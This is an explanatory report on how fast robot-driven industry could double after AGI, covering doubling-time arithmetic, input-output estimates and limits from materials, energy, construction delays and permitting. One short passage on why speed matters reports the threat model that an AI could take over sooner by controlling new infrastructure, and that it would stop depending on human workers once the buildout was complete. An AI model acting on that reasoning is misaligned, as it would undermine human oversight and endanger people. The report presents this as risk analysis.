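# Materials, energy, chips and permitting as limits on industrial growth after AGI

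## What robot doubling times measure and what could slow them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the cognitive work humans do, at a competitive cost. If such AI could also control robots, robots could staff the factories that make robots, as well as the mines, smelters and power plants that supply those factories. Each batch of robots would add to the workforce that makes the next. This expansion is called the robot buildout, and estimates of its speed vary widely. One view is that a fully automated economy could double about every year, another is that the first doublings would take several years before growth became fast, and a third is that scarce inputs would keep growth slow throughout. According to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its authors describe as rough, the number of robots in the world took six years to double most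 recently.

### How robots would make more robots

The fast estimates assume that AI can control robots well. Forethought's calculation starts when AI can move robots as well as humans move their own bodies. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that AGI would bring this ability with it. He reasons that doing every remote job already takes real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, so a system with those skills lacks only the arms, motors and grippers. He adds that human operators have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, which suggests that the hardware was adequate long before the operator could be automated. Still, the AI-controlled robots he cites fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which is much easier than relining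 a blast furnace. If robot control arrives years after AGI, the buildout starts that much later.

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) distinguishes two ways a stock of robots can grow. In Direct growth, people's factories make the robots, and existing robots don't help make more. In Replicative growth, working robots help make new ones, so output rises with the number in use. If a million robots are in use and a factory adds a constant million each year, the stock takes one year to double, two years to double again, and then four. Under Replicative growth, doubling times need not lengthen, because two million robots can make twice as many new ones as one million can.

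Robots also wear out, so robot production sustains its own growth only if robots make more robots than retire. Zaccone and colleagues express this as a ratio that must exceed 1: new robots per working robot per year, divided by the share of the stock that retires each year, with an adjustment for any change in productivity as the stock grows. In an invented example, if each robot accounts for 0.2 new robots a year and a tenth of the stock retires, the ratio is 2, and the stock grows at a rate of 0.1 a year, doubling in about seven years. If each robot accounts for 0.8 and the retirement rate is the same, the stock grows at 0.7 a year and doubles in about one year. Nobody yet has the production data to measure the real values, and the paper treats robot-made robots as a hypothetical.

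The self-replicating robots Forethought has in mind are a whole array of machines in many factories, making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, which can reproduce only as a group. It thinks a single machine that builds a copy of itself is unlikely. Binder's series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) describes some of the links: steel requires iron ore, coal and electricity; machinery requires steel, electronics and plastics; a factory requires concrete, steel and machinery. Many of the machines in such a chain would look nothing like a person. A self-driving excavator is as much a part of the chain as a humanoid on an assembly line, and a surplus of humanoids is of little use without the bearings needed to build more.

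Factories already make the equipment for other factories, but Binder argues that industry does not grow explosively today because extra factories would have no workers to staff them. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Robots that industry can manufacture would remove that limit, even without further inventions. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic theory, Trammell and Korinek (2023) likewise conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not.

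### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that grows at a steady continuous rate of *g* a year has a doubling time of 0.693/*g* years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The doubling time is about two years at a rate of 0.35, one year at 0.7 and six months at 1.4. The rate is continuous in the sense that new machines begin to add to growth as soon as they exist. A continuous rate of 0.7 therefore doubles a quantity in about a year, while growth of 70 percent from one year to the next takes about sixteen months to double it. Forethought's six-year doubling time corresponds to a continuous rate of roughly 0.12.

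Over six years, a quantity grows twofold if it doubles every six years, eightfold if it doubles every two years, 64-fold if it doubles every year, and about 4,000-fold if it doubles every six months.

Robot growth may speed up or slow down over time, so an estimate for the first doubling may be a poor guide to later ones. Forethought expects robots to become easier to make with experience, and estimates that their number would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Scarce inputs, by contrast, make each doubling take longer than the one before.

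### What doubles

A claim that robots double every year could refer to the number in use, which is a stock, or to yearly output, which is a flow, and the two can move quite differently. Factories had 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). That was more than double the number seven years earlier, but only 9 percent above the previous year, a pace at which the next doubling would take about eight years. Yearly output had slipped, with the federation's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025) putting installations in 2024 at 2 percent below their record of two years before. The number in use could still rise because factories were installing more robots than they retired.

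Growth in the number of robots is also a poor measure of growth in the wider economy while robots are few. Zaccone and colleagues start from an estimate of about 10,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Ten doublings would bring that to about ten million, or roughly one for every 800 people now alive. *The Industrial Explosion* says in a footnote that robot doublings will not at first match the speed of overall industrial expansion, and will begin to drive it only once robots make up a substantial part of the workforce.

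Electricity is a better gauge of the whole economy's size, because nearly all production uses it, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats energy production as probably the best single proxy. Power generation is also slow to double, because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment for each unit of output. Machine building can double much sooner, because it is small compared with what rapid growth would demand. Binder therefore declines to name one date on which "the economy" doubles.

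When Binder writes about the whole economy, he means physical output rather than gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces. Machines that make more machines would drive down the prices used to calculate GDP, so measuring output in dollars could badly understate how much steel or how many drones a country was making.

Doubling times also depend on the starting point. In a discussion of his posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder distinguishes between how fast an economy grows with today's equipment and how fast it could grow if planners had already chosen its equipment for growth. The same technology can therefore give very different growth rates. Robots, electricity and total output all double on the same schedule only once the economy has settled into steady growth.

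### Why the speed matters

Forethought argues that faster industrial growth would bring forward two dangers. A nation that led in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage over the rest of the world. Other things equal, AI could also overthrow humanity sooner, since many routes to a takeover pass through AI control of new physical infrastructure. Binder shows how much the value of a national lead depends on the doubling time. If output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, but if it doubles every six years, the same head start means only about a quarter more. An AI system that needs human workers for its electricity, chips and repairs would put its own supplies at risk by turning on them, and a completed buildout would end that need. These arguments concern how soon a state or an AI system could have such power, not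 whether it would use it.

### Four kinds of limit

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a robot that returns 200 percent a year and so pays for itself in less than six months. With outside investment, the stock of robots could grow even faster than that. The pace would then depend on how quickly robots could be built. However profitable robots are, physical supply and permission to build limit that speed, and they can slow it in four ways.

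Some inputs come from a finite stock, such as the ore in the ground. Miners tend to dig the richest and most accessible deposits first, so the cost of a ton usually climbs long before the metal runs out. The finite stock may hardly matter for the first few doublings. But if use of a metal keeps doubling, each doubling period takes about as much from the ground as all the earlier periods combined, so a deposit that looks ample at the start can shrink fast near the end.

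A limited flow is a ceiling on what suppliers can deliver in a year. Robot joints commonly use gearboxes. Suppose each robot needs twenty and the world's suppliers make ten million a year. Robot makers can then build at most half a million robots a year, however much steel and money they have. This can happen even when gearbox materials are plentiful, because the suppliers have too few machines. Robot output can rise again as suppliers add more.

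A delay, by contrast, does not limit how much can be built. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, though most factories take one to two years. A builder with enough crews and materials can start ten plants at once, but a half-built plant produces nothing, and the machines meant for it cannot yet help make more machines.

Limited flows often look like delays to the buyer. A power-plant turbine or large transformer ordered today may take years to arrive, but *The AI Industrial Explosion* attributes the wait to the length of the queue rather than the time needed to build each one. More turbine factories would shorten the queue, though they would not on their own make any one turbine quicker to build.

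Permission is another limit. If an authority refuses a permit for a copper mine, the mine does not open, even if the ore, machines and money are available. More production elsewhere in the economy does not lift the refusal, which stands until someone changes the decision or the rules. One project can run into all four limits. A company that gets its permit may still have to wait for trucks and spend years digging down to an ore body that will one day run out.

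### Removing a limit and waiting it out

Builders can bypass a limit through substitution, redesign, relocation or a change of rules. Otherwise, they must wait for supply to grow or for a job to finish. If copper is short, manufacturers can wind motors with aluminum; *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that such motors would be roughly 1.3 times the size and weight for the same output, which most industrial users could accept. If gearboxes are short, engineers can look for a joint design that doesn't need them. If one American state bans robot factories, Binder expects construction to move to a neighboring state. Each of these options has drawbacks, and relocation helps only if another place has the land and power and will allow the factories.

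*The Industrial Explosion* argues that resource shortages have never capped GDP growth, because people found substitutes, used materials more efficiently and got better at mining, and it guesses that the same will hold for robots. The historical record is stronger evidence that ways around shortages exist than that they come quickly enough. Past economies took decades to double, so a substitute that needed fifteen years to spread could still arrive within a single doubling. An economy that doubled every year would have to find enough material for fifteen doublings before that substitute had spread. AI might shorten the search for a substitute, but somebody would still have to build the plants to make it.

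To estimate how fast an AI-run economy could build, *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes construction at the fastest pace anyone has demonstrated. It keeps physical minimums, such as the time concrete needs to harden and the time a new chip factory needs to raise its share of working chips, but sets all regulatory and administrative time to zero. This is a political assumption that AGI will remove permitting as a limit. A court or a hostile legislature could still delay builders as long as those physical processes do.

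A delay lengthens the doubling time only if it recurs. If the first robot factories open two years late and nothing else changes, growth follows the same path two years later. But if every generation of factories needs two years before it can help build the next, that wait becomes part of the doubling time, and more productive machines can make up for only some of it.

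## The case that a fully automated economy could double in about a year

Estimates of a one-year doubling compare the equipment an economy has with the new equipment it could make in a year. If a billion dollars' worth of machines can make another billion dollars' worth each year, the stock can double in about a year. Deciding which machines to count is difficult, because the steelworks, mines and power plants that supply a robot factory would have to grow too.

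### Estimates from factory output and robot wages

Davidson and Hadshar start their Forethought note with American factories. In 2022, US manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of plant and equipment. (The note mistakenly gives these figures in billions, which does not affect the ratio.) If manufacturers made only plant and equipment, they would need about two years to produce as much as they already have.

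Davidson and Hadshar adjust this figure. They assume that the time needed to build factories slows growth only slightly. The ratio also ignores labor, which is very roughly half the cost of producing equipment. Robots should cost less than the workers they replace, and they can run a factory day and night, which Davidson and Hadshar think would more than offset the omitted labor cost. Their largest adjustment is for management. They suppose that superhuman AI directing the machines could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to roughly a year or less. Without that adjustment, the estimate would stay near two years.

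Manufacturing is also only part of the supply chain. Factories buy ore, electricity and transport from industries that need their own equipment, and a power plant needs far more equipment per dollar of output than most factories do. Counting those industries would lengthen the doubling time. But new factories could start producing before the two years were up, and this compounding would shorten it. If they started immediately, the same ratio would give a doubling time of about 1.4 years.

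For their other estimate, Davidson and Hadshar work out how soon a humanoid robot could earn back the cost of building it. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night would do three times as much work, and expert AI direction might double that, making the robot's work worth $240,000 a year. At a price of about $100,000, the robot would pay for itself in five months.

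Forethought considers a five-month doubling time too short. The $100,000 price includes only a small charge for the factory, because the maker spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the robots doubled every year, new factories would have to earn back their cost in one year, and the charge would be ten times as large. Doubling in five months would also mean building factories in weeks. Both problems ease if doubling takes about two years. The factory charge is then five times as large, but a robot has done nearly five times as much work as it could in five months. Davidson and Hadshar settle on one to two years, then reduce this to about a year or less by assuming that half of a robot's present cost pays for human thinking, which AI would do cheaply. They put less weight on this method than on the factory figures.

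Today's wages are an unreliable basis for the calculation. Robots that did the work of every manual laborer would drive down the price of manual labor, so once there were 100 million of them, each new one would earn less than $240,000. And even after a robot has earned $100,000, the motors and steel for another robot still have to be produced.

The note is inconsistent about its result. The main text puts early doubling times "on the order of a year", but the appendix ends with "a few years". After a decade, doubling every year would produce about a hundred times as many robots as doubling every three years. The appendix cites solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as precedents, which have doubled about every two years when demand was high. These cases show that manufacturers can expand a single product that fast. But each of those industries could draw workers, metal and electricity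 from a much larger economy, which would not be possible if the whole economy were doubling.

### Experience curves and later doublings

An experience curve describes how a product gets cheaper as its makers gain practice, usually by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. In the figures Forethought collects, costs halve after about three doublings of output across the whole economy, one to two and a half in hardware industries, and two to ten in energy industries. The only figure for robots, a single doubling, comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not publish the underlying data.

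If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Suppose the number of robots initially doubles every year, and the cost of making each one halves every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the three after that nine months, so the number of robots would rise about 500-fold in just over five years.

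Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots if each used 100 watts, as a human body does. Manufacturers have produced fewer than 100,000 so far, so the number could grow a billionfold, or double about thirty times, before energy runs short. After those thirty doublings, the doubling time would have fallen from a year to a few hours if costs halved every three doublings, or to a few days if they halved every five.

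Forethought reaches a similar limit from biology. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought takes days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time for robots. Some bacteria double in hours, but Forethought doubts that anything so simple could go on to build complex machines. The comparison with animals is also generous to the robots, because a fly builds its body from sugars and proteins that other organisms have made, while robots would have to start from ore.

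This argument is weakest when it extends from robots to everything else. Davidson and Hadshar warn that some other equipment might get cheaper more slowly, and that it could hold back growth if nothing could replace it. The risk is greatest for old industries. Humanoid makers have produced so few robots that a few large factories could double the industry's cumulative output several times over. Steelmakers and power companies have been producing for more than a century, so doubling their cumulative output would take an enormous amount of production. The cost of a humanoid could therefore fall by 90% while the cost of a power plant barely changed.

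### A toy economy of steel and machines

Binder's method includes the whole supply chain. It uses input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other. A made-up economy with two products is enough to show how the method works.

Suppose each new machine takes half a unit of steel. Producing one unit of steel a year requires one machine, and producing one machine a year requires half a machine. Nothing wears out and labor is free. In an economy with ten machines, five make five units of steel a year, and the other five turn that steel into ten new machines, which is a growth rate of 1.0 a year. Because new machines start work immediately, growth compounds during the year, and the economy doubles in about eight months.

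Now suppose that making one unit of steel a year requires three machines. Ten new machines still take five units of steel, but making that steel now occupies fifteen machines, so the economy needs twenty machines to make ten a year. The growth rate falls to 0.5 and the doubling time rises to about 17 months, even though the machine shops are as efficient as before. Someone who looked only at those shops, where each machine makes two more a year, would expect a doubling every four months.

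The same reasoning works for any number of industries. Let *x* be a list of every industry's yearly output. Steady growth at rate *g* then requires

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

where *A* gives the inputs that each industry uses up per unit of output, *D* the equipment it must replace, and *B* the stock of equipment it needs. In the toy economy, *A* contains only the half unit of steel per machine, *D* is zero, and *B* contains the machines that each industry ties up. The equation leaves nothing for people to consume. The fastest steady growth it permits is the maximum growth rate, also called the von Neumann growth rate after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to find it. The solution also gives the mix of industries that can sustain that rate. In the first version of the toy economy, half the machines make steel. If all ten began in machine-making, the economy would have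 no steel and could not grow until some of them moved.

### Results for American industry

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the equation to 398 US industries, using government tables for 2017. Binder starts with about $27 trillion of private plant and equipment and adds public roads, water systems and electric utilities, for a total of about $34 trillion. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year and structures 2 to 4 percent, so part of each industry's output goes to replacing what has worn out.

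He then replaces the workers with robots, which he prices at $30,000 each, and computing. Physical jobs need both, while other jobs need only computing. He uses Carlsmith's (2020) estimate that a quadrillion calculations per second would probably be enough to match a human brain. On that estimate, a server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data center, could do the work of about 130 people. A robot would pay for itself in roughly six weeks, but the economy would take far longer to double because most of the equipment it needs is not robots.

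The results depend heavily on how many hours a week the equipment runs. The Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they produce now and how much they could produce in an emergency, with round-the-clock shifts and realistic downtime for maintenance. Binder also calculates a theoretical maximum in which every plant runs all 168 hours a week. The table shows annual growth rates, and each row adds a cost to the row above.

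| Costs included | Current hours | Round the clock, with downtime | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (labor is free) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

With all output reinvested and every other cost included, the economy doubles in 1.2 years at round-the-clock operation and in nine months at 168 hours a week. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the two, since robots could change tools and make repairs faster than human crews but machines would still need to cool. The 168-hour figure is more doubtful because it assumes that machines lose value only with age, however hard they run. If wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would drop by about 0.09 at 168 hours a week, compared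 with about 0.025 at round-the-clock operation.

People would also consume some of the output. The last row uses a standard economic model of saving, in which people weigh consumption now against more consumption later. With round-the-clock operation, it gives a growth rate of 0.32 a year and a doubling time of 2.2 years. That rate is a little over half of 0.59, so it implies reinvesting a little over half of output, far more than Americans reinvest today. Binder thinks competition would push the share up. If two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the second's production after two years. Binder's essay for a general audience gives a shorter doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. That fits the 0.79 rate, which excludes mining costs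 and delays. At 0.59, reinvesting half would give a doubling time of about 2.3 years.

An economy growing at the maximum rate would have a very different mix of industries than today's. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery would rise from 1.1 to about 17 percent of output, and construction from under 5 to nearly 20 percent. Robot manufacturing would be only 1.4 percent and data centers 0.5 percent. The maximum rate therefore applies to an economy that planners have already rebuilt for growth. Starting from today's mix, with 13 percent of output going into the automated sector, *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the first doubling would take about five years.

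Robots and computing make up a small share of the total, but a tenfold increase in their cost would still slow growth noticeably. By Binder's figures, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, and the doubling time would lengthen from about ten and a half months to a year and a half. Binder writes that such an increase would not significantly affect growth. The economy would still grow extraordinarily fast, but the slowdown is not negligible. Costs could also be more than ten times higher, because Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing needed to match a brain spans four orders of magnitude. In a forum reply under the name djbinder, Binder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could be a strong drag on growth, though he expects costs to fall quickly enough that the drag would not last.

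The result does not depend much on American data. Binder repeated the free-labor calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data he considers unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54. The international tables have only 45 industries, and at that level of detail the rate for the United States is also 0.54 instead of 0.61. In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he says he found no reliable figures for China but would expect somewhat faster growth there, because Chinese production uses more labor.

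These rates all assume that machines can do every job that production requires. Binder argues that growth could continue for some time despite a few exceptions. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. That is a little over four doublings, or perhaps five years at these rates. This works only if those workers can learn the remaining task and live near enough to do it. A task that requires ten years of training would become a bottleneck much sooner.

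In Binder's view, economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation will not happen. His tables cannot settle whether it will. Grilo (2026) similarly says in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. The post shares a podcast interview with Binder, and the accompanying notes, Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, describe roughly annual doubling as the result "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". The calculation is conservative in that it adds no technology beyond automation. It is less conservative about energy, since Binder estimates that an economy that gave up fossil fuels at today's costs would have a doubling time closer to two years than one.

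### Production methods for cheap labor

Today's factories use durable, labor-saving machines because workers are expensive and borrowing is cheap. With robots, labor would be cheap and equipment scarce, so Binder thinks growth would be considerably faster once producers changed their methods. When he recalculated the maximum growth rate with such changes, using only methods that exist or once existed, he got 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. This rate again assumes that everything is reinvested, and he did not recalculate the effect of poorer ores on the new methods.

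He is most confident about removing whatever exists only for human workers. An automated mining company does not need a head office, a payroll department or trucks with cabs. Removing everything of this kind gives a rate of 0.88, if builders also work at the fastest pace anyone has demonstrated and never wait for permits.

Better management adds less. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder treats only about a third of the spread between plants as something AI could remove, and some of that gain would save labor, which is already cheap. Binder and Forethought's Davidson and Hadshar all arrive at a doubling time of about a year using existing technology, but only Davidson and Hadshar need a large gain from AI management to reach it.

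Cheaper, lighter machines that wore out sooner could speed up growth further. If the economy doubled every year, output would grow more than a billionfold over the life of a machine built to last thirty years, so for most of its life the machine would be an insignificant part of the stock. How much lighter machines could be is guesswork. The limits Binder uses for each kind of equipment are rough engineering estimates by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and are not based on measurements, though he thinks the total is more reliable than the individual figures.

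The gain from using more labor in place of machines is also uncertain. Economists have estimated how readily factories make this substitution by studying modest changes in wages. Binder applies their estimates to robots and computing that would do a worker's job for about 8 percent of the present wage. This is far outside the range of the evidence, and he warns against taking the results too seriously. Combining all four changes gives a growth rate of about 1.3 to 1.4 per year, or a doubling about every six months.

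US input-output tables, published since 1947, provide a separate check. In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder reports that the older tables give faster growth. With free labor, the maximum growth rate has more than halved over seven decades because manufacturers kept replacing workers with machines. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers may suit a robot economy better than a 2017 mill with five workers and far more machinery per ton. Binder let the calculation choose the cheapest method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017 for the 97 products he could compare. With human facilities removed and products matched by weight or energy content, the rate reached 1.12 per year, a doubling in about seven months. To reach 1.7 or 1.8, he had to include machinery he could compare only by inflation-adjusted price, along with uncertain gains from management and cheaper equipment,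 so the slower end of his range is much better supported.

### A billion humanoids a year

Some people expect robot production to rise much faster than this at first, because manufacturers could convert existing factories. Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* starts from about 10,000 humanoids a year at $100,000 each. If costs fall 20 percent with every doubling of production, a thousandfold increase in production would lower the price to about $10,000. A humanoid needs about a tenth as much material as a car, so Todd thinks the price could eventually reach $1,000. He doubles that to $2,000 in case the parts for fine movement stay hard to make.

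A $10,000 robot that worked continuously for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour. Todd allows about the same amount for maintenance, plus 3 cents for electricity. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but he expects that to become negligible within six years. The total would then be under $1 an hour, and he thinks demand at that price could quickly reach a billion robots a year.

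Todd estimates how soon industry could supply the robots by comparing their weight with that of the cars made today. Carmakers produce about 90 million vehicles a year, weighing 135 million tonnes in total. If converted factories could produce half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they would make nearly a billion a year, and they might reach that rate in under five years. Rapid conversion has a precedent in the Second World War, when American carmakers switched to planes and tanks within a few years. If car factories proved unsuitable, Todd calculates that robot output would take 17 years to reach a billion by doubling every year. But he guesses that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could speed up the historical pace two- to tenfold.

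A commenter in the online discussion *How quickly could robots scale up* guesses that robot production would reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence. Starting from 10,000 a year, output would have to double roughly every three weeks. The commenter reasons that the AI could absorb decades of manufacturing data in days and plan a six-month factory conversion that would bring output to about a million robots a year. The wartime record is a weaker guide to growth beyond that point because, by the commenter's own reading, combat aircraft production grew about tenfold in one or two years and then slowed to roughly doubling each year.

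Weight is also a poor measure of what a car factory can make. A press that stamps door panels cannot cut the gears for a robot's wrist. One reader of Todd's post objects that humanoids have more in common with surgical robots and chipmaking equipment than with cars. The reader argues that makers still assemble such machines largely by hand, that each humanoid would need lengthy calibration, and that moving from the laboratory to mass production would take twenty years. A participant in Asterisk's discussion *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* likewise expects ten to twenty years between a humanoid with human-level abilities and 100 million or a billion cheap ones. By comparison, Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* extends recent trends to project about 75 million humanoids in 2031, but calls this projection much more speculative than its figures for drones and wheeled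 robots.

A billion humanoids would not mean the economy had doubled, because converting car factories to build them only moves existing equipment from one product to another. Each factory can be converted only once. After that, more robots require more factories and power, and the slower rates in Binder's tables apply.

### Specialized parts and average prices

The objection about gears also applies to the input-output tables. They record dollar values for 2017, and an entry for machinery combines ordinary pumps with precision bearings that only a few firms can make. Binder replies that the tables are detailed enough for dollar figures to follow physical quantities closely. He points out that Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed the method, used it in 1945 to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. That is good evidence that the method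 works for steel, which thousands of buyers use in similar forms, but weaker evidence that it works for a component that hardly anyone bought in 2017.

The level of detail is also uneven. *The AI Industrial Explosion* lists purchases separately for 398 industries, but it has equipment per dollar of output for only about 70 broader ones, so a bearing factory gets the same equipment figure as the wider industry around it. The 2017 tables also don't include a humanoid robot industry. Binder builds one from a blend of machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment, and assumes that a robot factory needs the same plant as a car factory. If robot joints take much more equipment to make than car parts do, this approach misses the difference.

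In steady growth, an error of this kind may not matter much. Suppose precision-parts factories account for 2 percent of the economy's equipment in Binder's calculation but actually need five times as much as he assumes. The economy's total need for equipment then rises by 8 percent, and the growth rate falls from 0.79 to about 0.73. Binder makes a similar argument about semiconductors, which he says are too small a share of the equipment to hold back an economy already organized for growth. If chips take longer to make, the economy can build more chip factories. But he concedes that he may have missed a chip bottleneck hidden within a larger sector.

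That defense works only if suppliers can double their output by doubling their equipment and materials, and if they already exist in the right proportions. Suppliers are not in those proportions today, so a shortage of gearboxes could still hold back robot makers at first, even if gearbox factories eventually make up only a small share of the economy.

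## The case that the first doublings would take several years

American industry produces plenty of consumer goods and services, but too few machines and too little metal to double in size every year. Making more machines and metal also takes machines and metal. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics* (2026), Damon Binder calculates how long it would take to shift production toward them. He finds that electricity output, which he uses to measure the economy's size, could not double in the first two years after full automation, even if people consumed no more than they do now. It could double within about four years, and the next doubling would take about half as long.

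### A small automated sector in a large economy

Binder begins with a simplified economy. Investors put a fixed share of national output into a new sector that runs without workers. That sector reinvests everything it makes, so it grows at the maximum rate, while the old economy stays the same size. Total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old one. The time this takes is

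*t* = ln(1 + *gv*/*s*)/*g*

where ln is the natural logarithm, *g* is the new sector's growth rate, *v* is its capital intensity (the value of plant and equipment behind each dollar of yearly output) and *s* is the share of the old economy's output that goes into it.

Suppose the new sector grows at 0.6 a year and needs three dollars of equipment for each dollar of output. If investors put in 13 percent of national output, total output doubles in 4.5 years. If they put in 0.1 percent, it doubles in 12.5 years, so cutting the investment 130-fold less than triples the wait. With half as much investment, the sector is half as big at any given moment, so it reaches any given size one doubling later, or about 14 months at this growth rate. The growth rate matters much more. At 1.2 a year, the 13 percent investment would double total output in 2.8 years.

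Binder treats 13 percent as a rough upper limit because that is the share of American output that now goes into structures, equipment and housing. Even that is generous, because much of this spending replaces things that have worn out. A country that diverted all of it would let its existing factories and power lines decay, but the formula assumes the old economy stays at full size. It also assumes investors can turn any kind of spending into the equipment they want, but a crew that builds houses cannot quickly switch to making machine tools.

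### An industry-by-industry calculation

Binder's fuller calculation divides the American economy into 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides at each moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows, and people keep consuming what they consume today. Whatever the planner ultimately wants to produce, whether electricity or shoes, the best plan over a long enough period is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the chosen product near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long trip also does best by getting onto the highway early, even if it means a detour.

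Output of machinery and metals would double within months, construction would take somewhat longer, and electricity would take the longest. The table shows how many years utilities (electricity, gas and water) would take to reach each multiple of today's output if new equipment started work as soon as someone paid for it.

| Utilities output | Free labor, current hours | Robots and computing, current hours | Robots and computing, round the clock |
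|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Four times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Eight times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

By the third doubling, the economy has nearly reached the fastest-growing mix, and doubling takes close to the shortest possible time. Paying for robots and computing adds only a few months in total. Running equipment round the clock takes almost two years off the first doubling, because existing factories can make more machines from the first day.

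In his essay for a general audience, Binder describes how the market might bring this about. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, the prices of physical goods would rise, and the owners of idle or underused factories would have reason to run them harder. The extra shifts would need workers, however. His calculation assumes that human labor is replaced from the outset, even though it starts with almost no robots. He thinks that more people might work in factories during the boom, and they could fill some of the gap. If too few people took these jobs, the first doubling of electricity would take closer to four years than two and a half, even before any construction delays.

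### Delays, saving and scrap

Construction delays lengthen the first doubling. Binder supposes that an automated economy would need half a year to put up a building and about five weeks to install equipment, for an average delay of roughly four to six months. This is fast by present standards. With equipment running round the clock, the first doubling of electricity would then take about four years, compared with 2.4 years without delays. If the average delay were a year and the economy reinvested half its output, the first doubling would take nearly six years.

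Lower consumption also speeds growth, but only up to a point. With no construction delays, electricity doubles in 2.6 years if the economy reinvests up to half its output, 3.8 years at 30 percent and just under six years at 20 percent. Reinvesting more than about 70 percent brings no further gain, because the industries that make equipment are already expanding as fast as they can. A government that rationed consumption to win an arms race would therefore soon reach the point where more saving didn't help. With half of output reinvested and an average construction delay of half a year, Binder gets 4.3 years for the first doubling and 2.3 for the second.

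The planner could also tear down what the economy no longer needs and reuse the materials. America has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, much of it in housing, shops and offices that a fast-growing economy would not have built. When Binder allows this demolition, the first doubling of electricity comes at most a few months sooner, even if builders could recover an unrealistically large share of the assets' value. Most of the equipment is already making things people need, and surplus houses are of little use for building factories. Letting people put off buying durable goods makes almost no difference to the timing.

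Binder names possible errors in his timetable that would partly cancel out. The change could take longer if investors are slow to redirect their money or if early automated construction is slow. It could take less time if the economy has already moved toward automation and machine-making when AGI arrives. Binder also holds net exports fixed, so the planner cannot buy extra machine tools from China or Germany. A single country with willing suppliers could therefore start faster than he estimates, though the world as a whole could not.

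The timetable also starts at full automation, which may come well after AGI. In his essay, Binder calls a few years of delay in adopting AGI "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty about when it will arrive. That is fair when predicting the calendar date of the industrial explosion, but a four-year delay would double the time people have to respond between the arrival of AGI and the first doubling of electricity.

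### Robot production in 2025 and 2026

Binder's calculation uses only 71 industries, so it cannot show whether a single component would delay the first robots. Epoch AI's report on robot production examines individual components. It estimates how fast output could rise from its 2025 level if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work. The report assumes that human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, and it mostly sets aside the possibility of robots building robots.

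| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The doubling times come from the trend between 2022 and 2025. Epoch has little confidence in the humanoid figure, because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from half a million to a million, and because most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. Four-legged robots are a better guide because their buyers use them for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese makers of these robots have undercut the American firm Boston Dynamics by more than 90 percent, selling basic models for about $1,600. Robot arms show that growth can stall and then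 resume. Factories were already buying them in large numbers in the 1990s, but output then stayed flat for a long time until Chinese manufacturers started another period of growth in the 2010s.
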